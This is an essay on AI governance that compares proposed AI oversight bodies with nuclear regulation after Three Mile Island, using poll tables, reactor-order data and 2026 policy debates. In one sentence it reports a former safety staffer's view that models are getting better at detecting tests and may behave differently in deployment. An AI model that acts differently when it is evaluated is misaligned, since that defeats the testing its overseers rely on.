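No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident, though Congress could pass one. A $15 billion pool like the nuclear industry's, split among a dozen companies, would cost each of them at most $1.25 billion. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could easily afford that. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, as Alberto Toscano notes in *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), on the site nuclear-news. But a sum that easy to afford would hardly deter a company that expected to gain far more by releasing a model first.

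AI companies also lack a strong regulator. In September 2026 several of them signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that nobody can enforce it, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. INPO's history supports them. The government can still intervene, and it restricted or delayed access to new models twice in the summer of 2026, but it improvised both times.

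AI models are harder to compare than reactors. A lesson about a reactor valve can remain useful for decades, but companies replace their AI models within months and have no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

Competition may be the biggest difference between the two industries. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so a utility gained nothing when another had to shut a reactor. An AI company may win customers when a rival has to withdraw a model. INPO survived after electricity became competitive, so a body like it doesn't require monopolies. However, utilities could share advice about valves without giving away trade secrets, whereas an AI company that explains a safety problem in detail may reveal how it trained its model.

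### Proposals for self-regulation

Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading AI companies belong. They argue that voluntary schemes can use the companies' expertise without overburdening them.

Their evidence includes incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. We cannot tell from INPO's statistics what it would have achieved without the NRC, so the nuclear case supports voluntary schemes as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement. The recommendations are consistent with this, since two of the seven are for national regulators.

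Bhardwaj argued for self-regulation in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026). He writes that AI companies are "hostages of one another" because when one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow.

Bhardwaj's companies have a reason to imitate one another's recklessness, which is almost the reverse of what Rees meant. Rees described utilities that had a reason to restrain one another because each suffered from the others' recklessness. Bhardwaj is more convincing when he warns that the companies could all lose credibility and face legal consequences. That would give them a common interest like the utilities', but only if the public and the courts blamed the whole industry for one company's failure.

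Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives more weight to competition. He proposes that Congress require every large AI company to join an industry body that writes and enforces safety rules, supervised by a new federal agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because membership would be compulsory, no company could gain an advantage by staying out.

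This design uses legal compulsion in place of two of INPO's advantages, a strong regulator and weak competition. It doesn't need shared liability, which Thomas describes incorrectly for nuclear power. He writes that the government provides the insurance above the private $500 million, but the reactor operators provide it.

The difficulty is that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, all rich and influential. Thomas suggests independent directors and protection for whistleblowers, and argues that a small membership would be easier to watch. That is plausible for misconduct that supervisors can recognise, but less reassuring for AI, where they would depend on the companies to tell them what is dangerous.

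### The agencies the companies want

In mid-2026 the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each published a plan for regulation. Amodei modelled his on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Altman modelled his on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans.

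| Proposal | Model | Who would run it | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | FINRA | An industry body under a new federal agency | Suspend a model, fine a company or ban it |
| Amodei | FAA | A federal agency | Block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps compulsory later |
| Altman | IAEA | An international forum led by the United States | Control access to advanced models and markets through certification |

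Amodei's agency would fill the largest gap, because it could stop a company that ignored advice. It would not depend on companies sharing liability or agreeing not to compete, but it would need experts who understood the models as well as the companies did.

Hassabis's plan is closer to INPO because it starts with voluntary reviews. But INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, which could already shut plants when the utilities founded INPO. Hassabis's body would be weakest at the start, when companies were still deciding whether to take it seriously.

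Altman's forum would need powers that the IAEA lacks. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it cannot license reactors, and its safety standards do not bind most countries. Denying access to models and markets could give countries and companies a strong reason to comply, but it would also give the United States and its companies a great deal of power over everyone else.

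Critics of all these plans worry about regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, and startups mostly don't. In an essay on nuclear-news, Toscano treats the companies' warnings of catastrophe as a ploy to obtain rules that favour them. Thomas replies that the most advanced models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry. That answers the worry as long as the rules apply only to frontier developers.

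The companies' self-interest is not enough to tell whether the rules would be good. The utilities that founded INPO were protecting their industry, and the plants probably became safer as a result. A better test is whether the rules would ever cost the leading companies money or slow them down, which is where the NRC faltered at Davis-Besse.

Matt Stoller, a writer on monopoly power, argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), also on nuclear-news, that society can manage AI by applying existing laws, such as those on negligence and criminal fraud, to the people who build it. This would avoid creating a regulator that companies could capture. Thomas's objection is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it, so it has too little reason to fear being sued for one. Criminal penalties for executives would partly meet this objection, but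 courts would still usually act after the harm.

### The nuclear plant as an example

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presents the essay as a call for regulation, but the passages quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, are about how the companies should operate. Robinson wants redundant safeguards and unhurried planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to catastrophe. He thinks people in other industries have learned to work this way and AI companies have not.

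Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* says he has overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, which gives him some authority. But TMI-2 also had many layers of backup, and they did not protect it from the mistakes of operators trained for a different kind of accident. AI companies that copied only the layers would miss the more useful lesson of the reforms, which was to train people to recognise a failure and to pass on what others had learned.

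Robinson also recognises a limit to his advice. Nuclear experts can teach AI companies discipline, but not what to measure. Nuclear engineers know that they must keep water over the fuel, whereas he says that the AI industry has yet to define alignment, the task of making AI respect human values. He adds that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in use.

### The case against copying the NRC

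Some people think nuclear regulation became so excessive that AI should not copy it at all. Devanney, who wants to abolish the NRC, objects particularly to the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that regulators can keep tightening it, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, they can say that more protection is affordable. Trump based his 2025 order on a similar complaint, that the NRC guarded against remote risks and ignored the drawbacks of having fewer reactors.

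Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have, so a nuclear safety rule that keeps a coal plant open can lead to deaths. Delaying a useful AI system could also do harm, for example by holding up a medical discovery.

The NRC adopted a rule in 1988 that lets it consider costs when it wants improvements beyond "adequate protection" of the public, but not when it decides what adequate protection requires. Critics can reasonably say that a regulator can avoid weighing costs by defining adequate protection too strictly.

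The comparison with AI fails on the size of the possible harm. Engineers can estimate the worst damage a reactor accident would do, and even the meltdown at Three Mile Island did mostly financial damage. Nobody has a comparable estimate for advanced AI, so it is harder to say when precautions are excessive.

The NRC may have regulated too much and also inspected too little. The Kemeny Commission found both extensive rules and weak inspection at the agency, and the hole discovered in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in 2002 had grown while the plant was subject to a great many rules. An AI agency could repeat both mistakes if it concentrated on paperwork before a model's release and seldom checked what the company did afterwards.

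## Public reaction after 1979, and the AI backlash it is said to foretell

Some people want AI rules now because they expect an accident to bring worse ones later. They point to nuclear power. In their account, one frightening week at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned Americans against reactors, so utilities stopped building them. Pollsters had been asking about new reactors for years, and the government counted every order, so this account can be checked.

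### What the polls recorded

Writers usually say, citing a 1994 review by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, that Americans favoured new reactors by about 60 percent to 30 before the accident and split evenly afterwards, at about 45 percent each. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) printed results from two firms that asked about this regularly, Harris and Cambridge Reports. Harris's figures fit the usual summary fairly well, but Cambridge Reports found less support both before and after the accident.

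| Percent in favour–opposed | Last poll before the accident | Lowest support in the next three months | Late summer 1979 | After the Kemeny report | First half of 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 57–31 | 44–43 | 56–37 | 42–47 | 47–42 |
| Cambridge | 50–32 | 39–44 | 46–38 | 45–40 | 44–42 |

National samples of 1,000 to 1,500 people have a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so averages are more reliable than single polls. In both the Cambridge and Harris polls, average support was about 7 points lower in the two years after the accident than in the years before it. Average opposition was 10 points higher in Cambridge's polls and 16 higher in Harris's. Men's views returned almost to where they had been, but women's did not.

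The average share of people with no opinion fell from 17 percent to 9 in the Harris series and from 19 percent to 16 in the Cambridge series. Some writers report a larger drop, from over 20 percent to under 10, which neither series shows.

Much of the doubt about nuclear power predated the accident. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that by October 1978 Americans opposed having a reactor in their own community, 56 percent to 35. In a poll taken shortly after the accident, the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" had risen by only 2 points, to 30 percent.

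Only 15 to 20 percent of people wanted every nuclear plant shut for good. In 1980, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected proposals to severely restrict nuclear power, while Oregon's voters approved a halt to new plants until the federal government had somewhere to put the waste.

Opposition to new plants could also shift by 40 percentage points depending on what the poll question said about safety. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered, but no more than 26 percent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

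### Why the accident frightened people

Officials contradicted one another from the start. A vice-president of the utility said the accident was not serious, and a company spokesman ruled out a meltdown. The NRC soon said that a meltdown was possible. The company was probably more confused than dishonest, since its engineers did not know how badly they had damaged the core, but the public could not tell which it was. In poll after poll, majorities accused the utility of hiding the danger. Opinion of the NRC was split, with 44 percent saying it had performed well and 41 percent saying it had performed badly.

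The accident took up about 40 percent of the television networks' evening news in the first week, partly because there was little other news. Walter Cronkite of CBS told viewers that "the world has never known a day quite like today".

*The China Syndrome*, a film starring Jane Fonda and Jack Lemmon, had opened less than two weeks earlier. It is about a near-meltdown at a nuclear plant and the company's attempt to cover it up. *Newsweek* printed pictures from the film, and *Time* wrote that the plant spokesman's statements might have come from its script. An NRC report called the film's effect on public perception "immeasurable", and national polls cannot in fact separate it from the effect of the accident, because the two came so close together.

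The polls offer some evidence that coverage mattered. Support recovered over the summer as the accident left the headlines, then fell again when the Kemeny Commission reported in late October. The report described no new danger to the public, but its findings were damning, so people may have been reacting to those findings rather than to the amount of coverage.

Fonda, a longtime opponent of nuclear power, later said that her movement "became a caterpillar" after the accident, meaning that it had "legs". But three months after the accident, sympathy for the movement was only about 4 points higher than a year earlier, according to Resources.

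### Whether it stopped construction

Reason's *Nuclear Power* (2024) argues that the fearmongering after the accident "effectively killed nuclear energy in the United States". The claim dates back to at least the early 1980s, when Cohen and Lichter's article *Nuclear Power* blamed activists and especially the mass media for the lack of new orders. When regulators approved two reactors in Georgia, the Associated Press (2012) reported that fears raised by the accident had brought orders to a halt.

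Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped four years before the accident, as the yearly counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
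| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53, or 43 percent of all cancellations up to 2003.

The best explanation for the collapse is that utilities no longer needed the electricity. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3 percent after the oil shocks of that decade. A reactor takes about ten years to plan and build. At 7 percent a year, demand roughly doubles in that time (1.07^10 = 1.97), but at 3 percent it grows by only about a third (1.03^10 = 1.34). A utility that had ordered plants expecting 7 percent growth had far too many on order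 when growth slowed to 3 percent.

Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above through 1984.

Reactors were also getting more expensive to build. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent at about the time of the accident, and owners had to pay interest on half-built reactors that earned nothing. Construction costs had already been rising for years, partly because safety rules were multiplying and partly because companies started building with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, so utilities could avoid building plants at all. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without an accident like Three Mile Island.

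Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident led to new rules that delayed some plants already under construction and made them more expensive, but they conclude that the other causes together mattered more for new orders. They base this on timing and trends, and say that a proper test would compare states with faster and slower growth in demand.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reach the opposite conclusion using synthetic control. They combine data from other countries to match reactor construction in the United States up to 1979, then treat any later gap as the effect of the accident. They estimate that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident.

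That number is hard to believe. Utilities cancelled 71 reactors from 1979 onwards, so even if they had finished them all, the other 129 would have had to come from new orders, and utilities had ordered only 13 in the four years before the accident. The method also assumes that nothing else affected the United States alone after 1979, but the 1978 law did. Because reactors take so long to build, the American fleet would have kept growing for years on old orders, which makes the decline look later than it was.

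Poberejsky and Gex have a better argument in the 32 half-built plants that utilities abandoned between 1980 and 1984, up from three before the accident. A company that has already spent money on a reactor needs a strong reason to abandon it, and tougher rules after the accident could have been one. But interest rates also peaked in those years and there was a large surplus of power, so how much the accident contributed remains uncertain.

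After the accident, the government authorised almost no new plant construction until 2012. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists two construction permits in 1979, without giving the month, and none from 1980 to 2011. In February 2012 regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already allowed limited work on the site in August 2009. Poberejsky and Gex go further and wrongly write that no new plant received a licence for 30 years. Between 1980 and 1996, 51 reactors received full-power operating licences, and the number in service rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

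### How long the reaction lasted

Opposition to nuclear power kept growing after the initial shock. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after the far deadlier Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union in 1986. In March 1999, 60 percent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26 percent favoured it.

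Opinion has since moved in both directions. Gallup asks a broader question, whether people favour using nuclear energy at all, so its results are not directly comparable with the older ones. Common Dreams (2016) reported that Gallup found 51 percent in favour in 2015 and 54 percent opposed a year later, the first majority against since it began asking in 1994. Support among Republicans fell by 15 points between those two polls, though there had been no new American accident. By 2019 Gallup found the public evenly split, at 49 percent each. Bisconti (2022), in *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, reported the strongest support since her surveys began in 1983, though her firm polls for the industry and usually finds more support than Gallup does.

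Despite public fear after the accident, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire. Physics Today attributes the closure of American reactors in this period partly to cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand for electricity. AI has now revived that demand. In late 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from the reactor once it restarts, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. The New York Sun's *Trump, Bankrolling Three Mile Island Restart* describes federal financing for the project.

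### Preventing a backlash

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses this history to argue that safety protects innovation. It warns that a single large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, lead to heavy-handed rules and let China overtake the United States. The full text on Just Security recommends keeping AI experts in government, testing advanced models, creating a central system for reporting incidents and agreeing in advance who does what in a crisis.

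The commentary's evidence about nuclear power is weaker than it looks. It cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, but the second oil shock and very high interest rates came at about the same time and may also have contributed. It also reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed more nuclear power by 1984. Opposition was about 42 percent in early 1981 polls, so much of the increase came well after the accident.

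Nuclear power was also unusually easy to stop in 1979, since utilities already had more plants on order than they needed. Three Mile Island helped end a market that was already failing. The AI market is booming, with eager customers and investors, so an accident might do it much less harm. CNAS's recommendations don't depend on the comparison, though, because preventing a disaster is worthwhile even if the public would have forgiven it.

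### Using a warning shot

Since 2022 some people working on AI policy have drawn a more hopeful lesson. They expect politicians to ignore abstract arguments about AI risk until a warning shot, an AI accident that does visible harm but falls short of catastrophe. They take seven lessons from Three Mile Island:

1. An accident can change public opinion quickly.
2. The amount of physical harm does not determine how much attention an accident gets.
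3. Films and news coverage shape the reaction.
4. People react more strongly when they distrust those in charge.
5. People can fear a technology without understanding it.
6. Campaigners do better with allies. Anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Finland joined larger causes and largely succeeded, whereas the French movement stayed isolated and failed.
7. New laws on a complicated technology may achieve little, and the industry may respond more effectively than the government.

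They therefore advise campaigners to form alliances early and have detailed proposals ready. They concede that a single case is weak evidence.

The polls only partly support the first lesson, because much of the change in opinion faded within months. They support the advice about proposals more strongly than its advocates seem to have noticed. If opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how a question was worded, the public had no fixed demand in 1979, and whoever offered it a specific choice could strongly influence its answer.

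The same people also suggest preparing the public with realistic fiction about AI takeovers. This could backfire if the fiction leads people to fear the wrong kind of accident and demand the wrong protections. Rankin and colleagues found that at least a plurality of Americans wrongly believed a nuclear plant could explode like an atomic bomb.

### The reaction in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of both arguments. CNAS itself later published a commentary calling it a warning shot. Proposals in Congress now include a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, a pause in advanced AI development from Senator Elizabeth Warren, and a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a kill switch on advanced systems. Some of these proposals might have been made without the break-in. In October, company executives still thought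 regulation had no chance of passing for the time being, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

Like the break-in, Three Mile Island did little physical harm, but it set off a mass evacuation, while the break-in disrupted almost nobody's life outside the companies involved. Public reaction may therefore depend more on disruption than on injuries or the seriousness of what went wrong. Local opposition to data centres is a poor guide to public concern about AI accidents, because people can object to the noise or to higher electricity bills without worrying about accidents at all.

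The executives Curi describes are planning for an event the public could not miss, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI says it runs exercises for such scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable.

Much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws politicians turn to after a warning shot. People worried about AI risk had advised each other to have proposals ready, and the companies are following that advice. If the companies succeed, a warning shot could quickly lead to rules that still give the industry most of what it wanted.

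Their planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle. Too much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can download the published files needed to run open-weight models. The NRC could order a reactor to close in 1979, but no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Even a furious public might therefore punish the companies without removing the danger.
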